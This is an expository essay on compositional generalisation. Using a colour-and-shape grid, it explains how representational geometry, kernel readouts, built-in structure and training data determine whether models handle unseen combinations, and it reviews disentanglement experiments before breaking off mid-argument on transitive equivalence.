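# Why compositional generalisation depends on representational geometry and training data, not only on built-in structure

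## What it means to generalise to new combinations

Compositional generalisation is the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows the colour pink and what an elephant looks like can recognise a pink elephant at first sight. Machine-learning researchers want to know when a trained model can do the same, because any training set contains only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned web images, and found most of the table empty. Even phrases as ordinary as "tiny seat" occur rarely or never. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), a paper on AI models that control robots, cites evidence from the same year that such models can still struggle to combine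 skills they have already learned.

"Compositional generalisation" has no settled definition. According to *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026), some researchers use it interchangeably with "combinatorial generalisation", while others extend it to composing functions or whole tasks. In a language example from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a model trains on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", then has to carry out "jump twice and turn left". Much of the theory concerns a simpler case, in which the parts are features of a single input. A very small grid is enough to show how this case works.

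### A grid with empty cells

Take pictures that vary in colour (red, blue or green) and in shape (square, circle or triangle). Colour and shape are *factors*, the dimensions along which the inputs vary. Red is a *value* of the factor colour. A *combination* has one value for every factor, so this grid has nine. Suppose a model trains on six of them:

| | square | circle | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
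| red | held out | training | training |
| blue | training | held out | training |
| green | training | training | held out |

Dividing the cells into some for training and the rest for testing gives a *held-out split*. A *conjunction* is two or more values treated as a unit, such as red-and-square. With only two factors, every conjunction is full, meaning that it includes a value for each factor. If size is added as a third factor, red-and-square becomes a partial conjunction, shared by small and large red squares.

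Every colour and every shape occurs in the six training cells, so only the combinations in the three empty cells are new. A purple square would be a different test, because purple is a new value. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) varied how many values a test image was guaranteed to share with its closest training image, across more than 5,000 training runs on six image datasets. No model generalised properly to unseen values on any dataset, and almost every model was perfect on combinations it had trained on. Between those extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared values.

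With three or more factors, tests on held-out combinations can differ considerably in difficulty. A small red square is an easier test if training included small red circles and large red squares than if no training image shared more than one value with it. Papers also differ in how they choose the training combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) lists several rules in use, from covering every value at least once to drawing a random 70% of all combinations. Two papers can therefore report opposite results that are consistent with each other.

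The benefit of generalising to new combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 30 values in total but 59,049 combinations. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) states that when each of *d* factors is either shifted or not, training on a number of settings proportional to *d* could let a model generalise to a number of new settings that grows like 2 to the power *d*.

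### Three codes for the same grid

A model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and there are several ways to write a red square as one. A *one-hot* list has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The *multi-hot* code joins a one-hot list for colour to a one-hot list for shape, so red square becomes (1,0,0,1,0,0). This is the simplest disentangled representation, in which each factor has its own part of the vector. The *whole-combination* code is a one-hot list with nine positions, one for each cell of the grid, and red square has its 1 in the first position. A *mixed* code joins the multi-hot and whole-combination lists into a single list of fifteen numbers.

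All three codes hold the same information, since each one lets you recover the colour and the shape without error. They differ in which inputs resemble each other. The usual measure of resemblance is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results. In the multi-hot code, red square and red circle share a 1 only in the position for red, so their dot product is 1.

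| Code | No shared value | One shared value | Both values shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hot | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole-combination | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 1 | 3 |

*Representational geometry* is the pattern of such similarities, or of the corresponding distances and angles. In the multi-hot code, a red square is closer to a red circle (squared distance 2) than to a blue circle (squared distance 4), whereas in the whole-combination code it is equally far from both. The mixed code is a family of codes, because its whole-combination part can be multiplied by any number *b*, which changes the last entry in the table to 2 + *b*². Varying *b* can give any degree of mixture.

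Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, call a representation "compositionally structured" when the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many values they share. This definition is broad enough to include all three codes, even the one in which red things have nothing in common. Salience measures how much of the similarity comes from single values and how much from conjunctions.

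Such differences also appear in brains. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that followed visual cues equally accurately. While the cue was on screen, the researchers could decode the current rule from either monkey's neurons. In one monkey, a decoder for the rule still worked under conditions it had not been fitted on. In the other, it performed at chance under such conditions, although a decoder for the cue's shape still worked.

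### What a linear readout does with each code

A *linear readout* multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it must output 1 for red things on the grid and 0 for everything else. Many sets of weights do this perfectly on the six training cells. In the multi-hot code, one such set has a weight of 1 on red and 0 on the rest, and subtracting any amount from all three colour weights while adding it to all three shape weights gives another. In the whole-combination code, the weights for the three empty cells can be anything. The training data alone therefore do not determine the model's output on those cells, which depends on which of the fitting weights training produces.

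The standard procedure is gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) contains a short derivation of where it ends up. For a linear readout, each step adds some multiple of a training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they can only ever be a weighted sum of the training inputs:

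w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

The output for a new input x is then

f(x) = a₁(x₁·x) + a₂(x₂·x) + … + aₙ(xₙ·x)

where the dots are dot products. The coefficients a₁ to aₙ come from requiring the right output on every training input, and those equations also contain only dot products. The individual numbers in the code have dropped out, and the similarities alone decide the result. A model of this type, with a fixed representation and a trained linear readout, is a *kernel model*; the kernel is the function that gives the similarity of any two inputs.

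These weights also have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit the training data. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives a geometric explanation. If other weights also fit the data, the difference between the two solutions changes no training output, so it is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w, which is a weighted sum of those inputs. Adding a perpendicular vector to w always makes it longer, so the other weights must be larger. This result depends on the initial weights, because training ends at the fitting solution closest to them, a general result stated in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). Training that starts from zero reaches the smallest solution, while training that starts from weights that are not a weighted sum of the training inputs reaches a larger one.

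On the grid, the smallest-weights rule gives three different answers for the held-out red square, where the right answer is 1.

- **Multi-hot:** the weights are 5/6 for red, −1/6 for blue and green, and 1/6 for each shape. Red square gets 5/6 + 1/6 = 1. Blue circle and green triangle get 0, so all three empty cells come out right.
- **Whole-combination:** no training input has a 1 in the position for red square, so that weight stays at zero and so does the output. The model gives 0 on every empty cell, which happens to be correct for two of them.
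- **Mixed:** red square gets 0.6, and the other two cells get 0.1. Part of the fit rests on weights for particular training cells, and those weights contribute nothing on a new cell.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain the general tendency behind these numbers in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. Gradient descent tends to rely more on features with a larger magnitude, because a smaller weight on them has the same effect on the output. Enlarging the single-value part of the mixed code would move its answer for red square towards 1, and enlarging the whole-combination part would move it towards 0.

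The rule of choosing the smallest weights selects a solution within one representation, but it is a poor guide to which representation is better. The mixed code fits the training cells with the smallest weights of the three (a sum of squares of 0.55, against 0.83 for multi-hot and 2 for whole-combination), yet its answers are worse than the multi-hot ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* gives a similar example with real data. Preprocessing images of handwritten digits halved the test error of a kernel model, from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

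The multi-hot code isn't best for every task either, because its readout can only add a number for the colour to a number for the shape. Fascianelli and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four stimuli, a circle and a triangle in red and in blue. If the four points form a square in the space of neural activity, a readout that learns shape from the red items also works on the blue ones without further training. But no linear readout of that square can put red circles and blue triangles in one class and the other two stimuli in another (the "exclusive or" problem). If the points are scattered at random, a linear readout can make that classification, but a readout that learns shape from the red items no longer works on the blue ones.

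### Fixed representations and feature learning

So far the code has stayed fixed while only the readout learned, as in many practical systems. Uselis and colleagues study image encoders such as CLIP, which matches pictures to captions. In CLIP, the vector for a phrase like "a photo of a cat" serves as a ready-made linear readout. They restrict their results to linear readouts because a powerful enough readout could memorise the grid cell by cell, and then any encoder that gives different inputs different vectors would look compositional.

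A whole neural network can also behave like a kernel model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a "lazy" regime, in which the internal representation hardly changes during training even though the output changes a great deal. Very wide networks enter this regime under a common choice of initial scale. The alternative is *feature learning*. Researchers dispute its exact definition, but it requires at least that the network's internal response to a given input changes. The paper shows both regimes in a small network of 200 units trained to imitate a network of three. The 200 units turn to line up with the three target directions when the network's output is scaled down, but they barely move when it is scaled up, even though the error still falls.

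This limits what one can infer from the grid. A network that learns features can change its own similarities, so it may need far less data. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports this for a task in which networks judge whether two symbols are the same or different. The lazier the training, the more data the networks needed. Simon and colleagues warn that theories with frozen features often overestimate how many examples a network needs. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, meaning further training on a narrower task, happens close to the lazy regime. Kernel models therefore seem a reasonable first approximation for some current practice, but a doubtful one for networks trained from scratch.

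### What else decides the empty cells

The multi-hot code represents colour and shape separately, and it succeeded on the split above. If we keep the same code and task but train on only three cells (red square, blue circle and green triangle), each value still occurs in training. But "red" and "square" now predict the right answer equally well, so the smallest-weights rule gives each a weight of 1/2. The readout then gives 1/2 for both a red circle and a blue square, so it cannot distinguish a red thing from a blue one. Success on the empty cells therefore depends on something besides keeping colour and shape separate.

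Researchers have given three main explanations of what lets a model generalise to new combinations. The first is built-in structure. On this view, a model designed to keep the factors separate should recombine them correctly, for instance if it has an independent sub-network for each factor, as some of the models tested by Camposampiero and colleagues do. The second is geometry. Lippl and Stachenfeld argue that the similarities between inputs limit what a model can generalise to and affect which of the possible solutions it learns. The third is training data. Uselis and colleagues conclude from their 2025 experiments that success comes from the variety of combinations in training, and that more images of the same combinations do not help.

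## The case for building separate factors into a model, and its early tests

The argument for built-in structure starts from how quickly combinations outnumber values. If each of *k* factors can take *n* values, there are *n* × *k* values in total but *n* to the power *k* combinations. MPI3D, an image dataset that several of the studies below use, shows objects on the end of a robot arm. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022) counts 100 values across its seven factors, and these values combine into 1,036,800 images.

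A model that learns what each factor value does to an image should need far fewer training examples than one that learns how whole images correlate with answers, which needs examples of most combinations of values. The number of examples should also grow only slowly as the number of factors rises. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) makes roughly this argument. Separate codes such as the multi-hot one ought to help, because what a readout learns about red from circles then also applies to squares.

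*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) makes the same point in terms of probability. Suppose no training image shows a yellow circle. A model that estimates how often each pair of colour and shape occurs will give yellow circles a probability near zero. A model that estimates colours and shapes separately and multiplies the results will give them a positive probability, because yellow things and circles both occur in training. This second estimate is slightly wrong about the training set, where yellow and circle never occur together, so fitting that set more closely moves a model away from the estimate. This is a reason to build the separation into the model rather than rely on the data to produce it.

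The idea is older than deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by proposing that mental representations have parts that rules can rearrange, and they doubted that neural networks could match it without such parts. Disentangled representation learning also requires representations to have parts, but relies on training to find them.

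The usual tool is an autoencoder, in which one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that list. The β-VAE, a popular version, adds a penalty of adjustable strength β that pushes the numbers to be independent of each other. If this works, one number tracks colour, another tracks size, and so on. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, quote Duan and colleagues (2020) on the hope behind such methods, that the numbers "should capture the compositional structure of the world".

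Some early results were encouraging. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) cites van Steenkiste and colleagues' 2019 work on abstract visual reasoning as part of the evidence that disentangled codes let later models learn from fewer examples. According to Mahon and colleagues, Esmaeili and colleagues (2019) left certain pairings of digit and style (line thickness, for example) out of a set of handwritten digits, then presented reconstructions of the missing pairings. This is fairly thin support. Learning from fewer examples is a different benefit from handling new combinations, and Mahon and colleagues object that a good reconstruction reveals little about the code, since the network may have learned to copy its input.

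### A guarantee and its conditions

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved that, under certain conditions, a model that fits its training combinations must also be right on the others. Their running example is an image of two sprites (simple flat figures), each with its own position, shape, size and colour. A renderer draws each sprite on its own canvas, and a combining step lays one canvas over the other:

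f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ list the factor values of the two sprites, φ₁ and φ₂ draw them, and C combines the drawings. Any function can be written in this form if C computes the whole function. The theorem therefore depends on the further assumption that the model and the true process share the same C, so training only has to find φ₁ and φ₂.

The proof is easiest to follow when C just adds the two drawings. If z₁ changes slightly while z₂ stays fixed, the image changes by exactly as much as φ₁ does, whatever z₂ is. Observing the change with one choice of second sprite therefore determines it for every other choice. Adding up such changes from a known starting point recovers φ₁ everywhere. The same steps recover φ₂, and C then gives the image for any new pair.

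This argument requires every setting of a sprite that occurs in the test to also occur somewhere in training, a condition that Wiedemer and colleagues call compositional support. This condition is not enough on its own. The three-cell training set on the colour and shape grid met it, but no two of its cells differed in colour alone or in shape alone, so a model could not separate the contributions of colour and shape. For continuous factors, the theorem excludes the analogous case by requiring that each factor can vary a little on its own around every training point.

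The training images must also show everything that C can hide, a condition called *sufficient support*. If the front sprite covers part of the back one, that image does not determine the hidden pixels. Training then needs more images with the same back sprite and the front sprite elsewhere, so that every pixel of the back sprite is visible at least once. The condition also applies to the properties of a single object. Strong blur makes a square look round, which hides its rotation. When Wiedemer and colleagues showed a model different rotations only under strong blur, it learned colour but not rotation. The remaining, more technical assumptions are that the functions are smooth, the learned and true drawings agree at one starting point, and the model fits the training data perfectly.

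The experiments compared a compositional model, which had a separate renderer for each sprite and a fixed combining step, with a single network of about the same size. Both models received the true factor values as input and produced an image. R² measures how closely that image matched the correct one. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always producing the average image, and a negative score is worse than that.

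| Training images | Model | R² within the training region | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Single network | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| One sprite varies, the other stays at a base setting | Single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite varies, the other stays at a base setting | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Both vary but stay similar (wide band) | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.945 |
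| Both vary but stay similar (narrow band) | Compositional | 0.867 | 0.589 |

The single network could do the task, as its score after training on random combinations shows. But it failed on new pairs even though its inputs were perfectly separate. The separate renderers and fixed combining step raised the score from −0.500 to 0.951 with the same inputs and training images.

The results also depended on the training data. In the narrow band, the two sprites were so alike that the front one always hid part of the back one, and the compositional model's score dropped to 0.589, with large differences between runs. When training left out a range of horizontal positions for one sprite, errors rose in exactly that range. A test on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with several solid objects, gave similar results. R² was 0.676 within the training region and 0.632 outside it, but fell to 0.560 and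 0.345 when the training data had a gap.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a version of the model that draws with transparency violates sufficient support on any training set, yet scored 0.979 on all combinations. The theorem still supports the structure-first view only in a restricted form, because separate factors are part of the set-up and the guarantee also depends on a known way of combining them and on suitable training data. Wiedemer and colleagues consider a known combining function roughly realistic for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music. In language, a model would have to learn this function. The theorem also assumes that the true factor values are given, so it doesn't establish whether an encoder can recover them from an image of a new combination.

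### Tests on learned codes

Several groups had tested that question before the theorem appeared. Montero and colleagues recount that in their 2021 experiments, models with highly disentangled codes succeeded when the training data lacked only one combination of values across all the factors, but failed when it lacked every image that paired certain values of one factor with certain values of another.

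Schott and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 17 methods and more than 2,000 trained models. The models had to infer the factor values behind an image. For β-VAE and related methods, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the values from the code. One dataset, dSprites, consists of simple white shapes on a black background. Its training images had at least one of horizontal position, vertical position and rotation at the low end of its range, and all the other images were used for testing. Each value therefore occurred in training, and the split did not depend on shape.

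The R² of β-VAE fell from 0.782 on a random split to 0.001 on the new combinations in dSprites, and from 0.794 to −0.062 in MPI3D. It hardly changed on Shapes3D (0.999 and 0.996), which shows a coloured object in a coloured room. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easy because its layout is fixed, so a model can read the colour of the floor or the wall from the same spot in every image. In MPI3D, the model first has to find the tip of the robot arm.

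Networks trained directly on the factor labels also lost accuracy, so the failures were not limited to disentanglement methods. The best of the 17 methods reached only 0.49 on the new MPI3D combinations. A different kind of built-in structure helped in one case. Some dSprites shapes look the same at several rotations, so the researchers repeated the test without these ambiguities. CoordConv, a network that receives each pixel's coordinates as an extra input, then scored 0.991 on new combinations, compared with 0.533 for an ordinary convolutional network and 0.043 for β-VAE.

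When an autoencoder draws a new combination wrongly, the encoder may have misread the image, or it may have produced the right code and the decoder may have failed to draw it. Montero and colleagues investigated this in the 2022 paper. To encourage well-separated codes, they gave the model two images and an instruction such as "shape", and trained it to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. The codes they examined typically scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of disentanglement. The researchers withheld squares on the right side of the picture in dSprites, blue and purple pills in Shapes3D, and cylinders in half of the vertical range in MPI3D.

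The models typically got the position or colour of a new combination right but its shape wrong, for instance drawing an ellipse instead of a square. The encoder's codes were also wrong. On dSprites and Shapes3D in particular, the encoder placed new combinations among those it had trained on. It made similar errors when the researchers trained it directly to output the factor values and when they paired it with a frozen decoder that had trained on every combination, so the decoder cannot be the whole problem.

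The models did handle new pairings of floor colour and wall colour in Shapes3D, and of object shape and background colour in MPI3D. Montero and colleagues point out that the two factors in each pair affect different pixels, so a model can learn each one from its own region of the image. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so a model also has to learn how they interact. Two newer designs, including one with discrete codes for factors such as shape, also failed on interacting pairs. This interpretation fits both Schott and colleagues' explanation of why Shapes3D is easy and the role of the combining function in Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem, although neither set of experiments tested the theorem.

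Xu and colleagues varied β to test whether more disentanglement improves generalisation to new combinations. They trained autoencoders on a random tenth of the images, froze them, and fitted linear readouts on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. On dSprites, a higher β produced higher disentanglement scores but worse predictions on new combinations, and in most cases the best setting was no penalty. Readouts from the layers just before or after the code were often better than readouts from the code itself. The researchers also trained autoencoders whose code is a short message of discrete symbols. Features computed from these messages generalised better than the disentangled codes, especially when labels were scarce.

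Other studies found a positive relation between disentanglement and performance. Schott and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63, and Mahon and colleagues report 0.85 for a measure of their own. However, these studies compared different methods, which may differ in much besides disentanglement, whereas Xu and colleagues varied the penalty within a method. Most of Mahon and colleagues' scores on new combinations were also close to chance on two of the three datasets, so they draw no conclusions from either of those datasets alone.

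That correlation comes from a test in which Mahon and colleagues withheld one pairing of shape and size, trained an autoencoder on everything else, and then trained a small network to predict the factor values from the autoencoder's code. They repeated this for several pairings and averaged the results. The β-VAE scores below are adjusted for guessing, so 0 means chance or worse and 100 means perfect.

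| Dataset | Factor to name | New combinations | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 0.00 | 82.35 |
| dSprites | Size | 61.55 | 66.24 |
| Shapes3D | Shape | 33.00 | 96.30 |
| Shapes3D | Size | 67.70 | 96.90 |
| MPI3D | Shape | 89.00 | 90.53 |
| MPI3D | Size | 3.66 | 77.44 |

On new combinations, the models fail completely on shape in dSprites, while in MPI3D they get shape almost entirely right but fail on size. In all three datasets, they do worse on the factor with fewer values. That factor is shape in dSprites and Shapes3D, and size in MPI3D, which has six shapes but only two sizes. A likely reason is that with only two sizes, leaving small cylinders out of training means that every cylinder in training is large. A readout that infers size from shape would then be right about every cylinder in training and wrong about every one in the test. Some of the failure may therefore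 come from the training data and the readout rather than the code. More supervision did not prevent the failure. MTD, which uses the factor labels to separate its code, scored 0 for shape on new dSprites combinations, compared with 99.66 on the random split.

Mahon and colleagues doubt that their readout network learned rules of this type, because a linear readout, which they consider too simple to learn them, did even worse. But linear readouts recovered the factors poorly from these codes in general, averaging 46% for β-VAE on dSprites, against 89% for the small network. The linear readouts' failure on new combinations is therefore weak evidence about what the network had learned.

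### Whether the codes were at fault

Defenders of disentanglement can reply that these were the wrong codes to test. In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) blame the use of a single number for each factor and propose a vector instead. They converted several existing methods to use vectors and tested them with the same protocol as Xu and colleagues. On new Shapes3D combinations, the change raised R² from 0.46 to 0.88 for FactorVAE and from 0.45 to 0.87 for β-TCVAE, both relatives of β-VAE.

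Better separation does not explain these gains. The disentanglement score of β-TCVAE fell from 0.65 to 0.31 as its generalisation improved. Yang and colleagues also ran a control with artificial codes, which shows that single numbers can be enough:

| Artificial code, one number per factor | Disentanglement score | R² on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True values, rescaled and shifted differently for training and test | 0.99 | 0.46 |
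| True values, mixed together by a random invertible matrix | 0.18 | 0.99 |

The mixed code worked because a linear readout can undo a linear mixture if the mixture is the same in training and test. The shifted code kept its factors perfectly separate but failed because it moved the new combinations away from where the trained readout could decode them. In this control, separation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Vectors may still be easier to learn than single numbers, perhaps because they let more information through. But Yang and colleagues used only random splits, so it remains unclear whether vectors would help when training lacks a whole range of pairings, as in Montero and colleagues' tests.

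*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) follows up the suggestion that the earlier models failed because they did not divide images into their constituent parts. It tests Slot Attention, which represents each object in its own vector, after training on Shapes3D without half of the pill's colours or on dSprites without half of the heart's rotations. Slot Attention handled some of the withheld ranges on which the earlier models had failed.

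In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) also build in the operations on the code. Their network stores an object as a sum of bindings, each joining a role, such as colour, to a value, such as red. The role vectors are perpendicular, so multiplying the sum by the vector for colour returns only the colour. After training without red squares, one layer of this network made smaller errors on them than one layer of ordinary attention or of a ResNet, a standard type of network, even when the factors interacted. This agrees with Wiedemer and colleagues' result that constraining how the parts combine can help. But Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz supplied the factor values by hand, so the experiment did not test whether a model can extract them from images.

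The tests on learned codes cannot rule out that models failed because those codes were imperfectly disentangled. On dSprites, the single number in Mahon and colleagues' β-VAE code that best identified each factor's value scored only 25 out of 100 on average. Montero and colleagues' codes were much better disentangled, but only on combinations from training. According to Mahon and colleagues, Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that a model can always learn an entangled code that appears disentangled on the available data. When Schott and colleagues gave their readout network the true factor values instead of a learned code, R² was at least 0.996 on every split. This suggests that the learned codes caused the failures, although the success is unsurprising because the readout only had to copy its input.

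Under this defence, disentanglement cannot explain how the encoder came to generalise, because a code counts as disentangled only if it is already correct for unseen combinations. The rest of the model might still be able to recombine factors that it receives separated. Montero and colleagues tested this in 2021 by feeding it perfectly disentangled codes, and they got the same outcome as before.

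## The case that similarities between inputs limit generalisation

If models fail even with perfectly disentangled codes, poor separation cannot be the only obstacle. Lippl and Stachenfeld argue that the similarities between inputs also limit generalisation. They proved this for kernel models, which train a linear readout on a fixed representation. If the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many values they share, the model's output for a new combination of values must be a sum of numbers, one for each part of the combination that also occurred in training. A kernel model can in principle solve tasks whose right answers have this form, but it cannot solve other tasks, even though they may look very similar.

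### Which representations the theory covers

Representations with this property are compositionally structured. All three codes from the colour and shape grid have it, but a code in which red resembles orange more than it resembles blue does not.

Lippl and Stachenfeld deliberately exclude such resemblances. Suppose a model has to judge whether two people belong to the same family, and it already represents relatives as similar. It could then judge a new pair correctly from that similarity alone, without recombining anything it had learned. With a compositionally structured representation, the model can base its answer only on the values that a new combination shares with the training combinations.

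Wide networks with random weights preserve compositional structure in their inputs. Each unit in such a network takes a randomly weighted sum of the input and applies a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The similarity of two inputs after this layer is the average, over all units, of the product of the unit's two responses. In a small layer, this average depends on the particular weights drawn. As the layer becomes infinitely wide, the average approaches a value that depends only on the lengths of the two input vectors and the angle between them. Compositionally structured inputs all have the same length, and the angle between any two depends only on how many values they share. The same is therefore true of the layer's outputs, so the argument can be repeated for the next layer.

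For example, in a multi-hot code for colour and shape, scaled so that identical inputs have a similarity of 1, inputs that share zero, one or two values have similarities of 0, 0.5 and 1. After one very wide random ReLU layer, these become 0.32, 0.61 and 1. The first shared value now adds 0.29. If the second added the same amount, identical inputs would have a similarity of 0.90, so the remaining 0.10 comes from sharing the specific combination of colour and shape. The layer has mixed the two factors slightly, but similarity still depends only on the number of shared values.

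Lippl and Stachenfeld point out that common kernels such as the Gaussian also preserve the property, as does the kernel that describes a very wide network trained in the lazy regime. The theory therefore covers some networks in which every layer is trained, as well as readouts trained on frozen networks.

Cheng and Lippl (2026) show in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* that, for two factors, each of these representations is equivalent to a code with four parts: a one-hot list for the first value, another for the second value, a third for the pair, and a single unit that is always on. "Equivalent" means that a rotation turns one into the other, which leaves all the dot products unchanged. This is the mixed code from the grid example with a constant added. The representations differ only in the relative sizes of the parts.

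### Why unseen conjunctions drop out

Lippl and Stachenfeld's main theorem is that, for any kernel model with a compositionally structured representation, the output is a sum with one term for each conjunction of values (a single value being the smallest conjunction) that the input shares with at least one training input. They call this computation "conjunction-wise additive".

The proof starts from the formula for a kernel model's output, with K for the similarity of two inputs:

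f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

The next step splits each similarity into the contributions of what the two inputs share. With colour and shape as the factors, this gives

K(x, xᵢ) = δ₀ + δ₁[same colour] + δ₁[same shape] + δ₁₂[same colour and same shape]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. δ₀ is the similarity of inputs that share nothing, δ₁ is what one shared value adds, and δ₁₂ is what a full match adds beyond what its two shared values add. In the ReLU example, these numbers are 0.32, 0.29 and 0.10.

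Substituting the second equation into the first sorts the training coefficients into groups:

f(x) = δ₀ × (sum of all aᵢ)
 + δ₁ × (sum of aᵢ over training items with the colour of x)
 + δ₁ × (sum of aᵢ over training items with the shape of x)
 + δ₁₂ × (sum of aᵢ over training items with both)

The first line is the same for every input, so it can be absorbed into one of the others. The second depends only on the colour of x, the third only on its shape, and the fourth on the pair. Calling these f₁, f₂ and f₁₂, the output for a training combination is

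f(x) = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape)

For a new combination, no training item has both the colour and the shape of x. The last group is empty, its sum is zero, and the output is

f(x) = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape)

The mixed code on the grid, trained on six cells to pick out red things, shows the terms at work. Solving for the six coefficients gives these terms for two red inputs:

| Input | Colour term | Shape term | Pair term | Output |
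|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (training) | 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 1 |
| Red square (new) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 |

The model gives exactly the right output for the red circle, but more than a quarter of that output comes from a term that cannot contribute to any other cell.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also explain the theorem in terms of readout weights. The weight for an unseen conjunction keeps its initial value of zero, as the weight for red square did in the whole-combination code. Starting from random weights would not help, because it would only add an arbitrary number to the output.

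The same proof works for any number of factors, with one group of training items for each possible conjunction. A small red square contains three single values, three pairs and one triple. If no small red square occurred in training, the model cannot use the triple, but it can still use any of the pairs that did occur. So a small red square is an easier test if training included small red circles and large red squares, which each share a pair with it.

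### A limit on generalisation, not on capacity

The theorem doesn't restrict what the model can learn about its training set. If the representation gives the full conjunction some weight of its own (δ₁₂ above zero), the pair term can take a different value for every training combination, so the model can fit any answers, even random ones.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of a task that a readout from the multi-hot code cannot learn. The readout in effect gives each item a score and chooses the item with the higher one, but no set of scores lets rock beat scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beat rock. According to Cheng and Lippl, a kernel model that also encodes pairs can memorise all three results.

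The mixed code has a position for red square, and for any task, some set of readout weights would give the correct output on all nine cells. But gradient descent doesn't find those weights. The limit on generalisation therefore comes from the similarities between inputs together with the learning rule, and perfect accuracy on the training set is no evidence that the model will generalise to new combinations.

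Encoding conjunctions of factor values lets a model fit training sets that a readout from the multi-hot code cannot. But with two factors, the model's answer on a new pair is still the sum of two numbers, one for each factor's value, which complicates the case for built-in structure.

### Sorting tasks by whether a sum can solve them

For two factors, there is a quick way to check whether a task is additive. Take any two values *a* and *b* of the first factor and any two values *c* and *d* of the second. If the output is f₁ + f₂, then

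f(a, c) + f(b, d) = f(a, d) + f(b, c)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. A task that breaks this equation is not additive. If the answer is yes or no, only the sign of the output has to be right, which makes the test easier to pass. The table applies this idea to the examples that Lippl and Stachenfeld discuss.

| Task | Right answer | A sum that gives it on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
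| Symbolic addition | The sum of two items' hidden numbers | v(first) + v(second) |
| Symbolic multiplication | The product of two items' hidden numbers | None |
| AND | Whether two statements are both true | 1 for each true statement, minus 1.5 |
| Exclusive or | Whether exactly one of two statements is true | None |
| Transitive ordering | Which of two items ranks higher | r(first) − r(second) |
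| Transitive equivalence | Whether two items belong to the same group | None |
| Context dependence | The category of the feature that the context selects | f₁₂ + f₁₃, if each context occurred with each feature value |

In *symbolic addition*, the model receives two items, each with a hidden number, and must output the total. Lippl and Stachenfeld use nine items with the numbers −4 to 4. In one version, the training set contains only the 17 of 81 possible pairs in which at least one item stands for 0. No training answer is above 4, but the test includes the pair 4 and 4, whose answer is 8. A readout from the multi-hot code gives the correct answer because the pairs with 0 determine each item's number. Representations that also encode pairs give answers that are proportional to the correct totals but too small.

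Multiplication does not satisfy the equation. If each factor can be 1 or 2, one side is 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 and the other is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. This depends on the form of the output, since the task would be additive again if the model had to output the logarithm of a product of positive numbers.

### Equivalence and ordering

In the *transitive equivalence* task, six items belong to two hidden groups, say A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other. The model trains on some pairs, labelled "same" or "different", and then judges new pairs. Having learned that A = B and B = C, it should conclude that A = C. Cognitive scientists study this ability in people as "associative inference".

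To see why no sum can do it, suppose that a positive output means "same" and a negative one "different". Four new pairs then require

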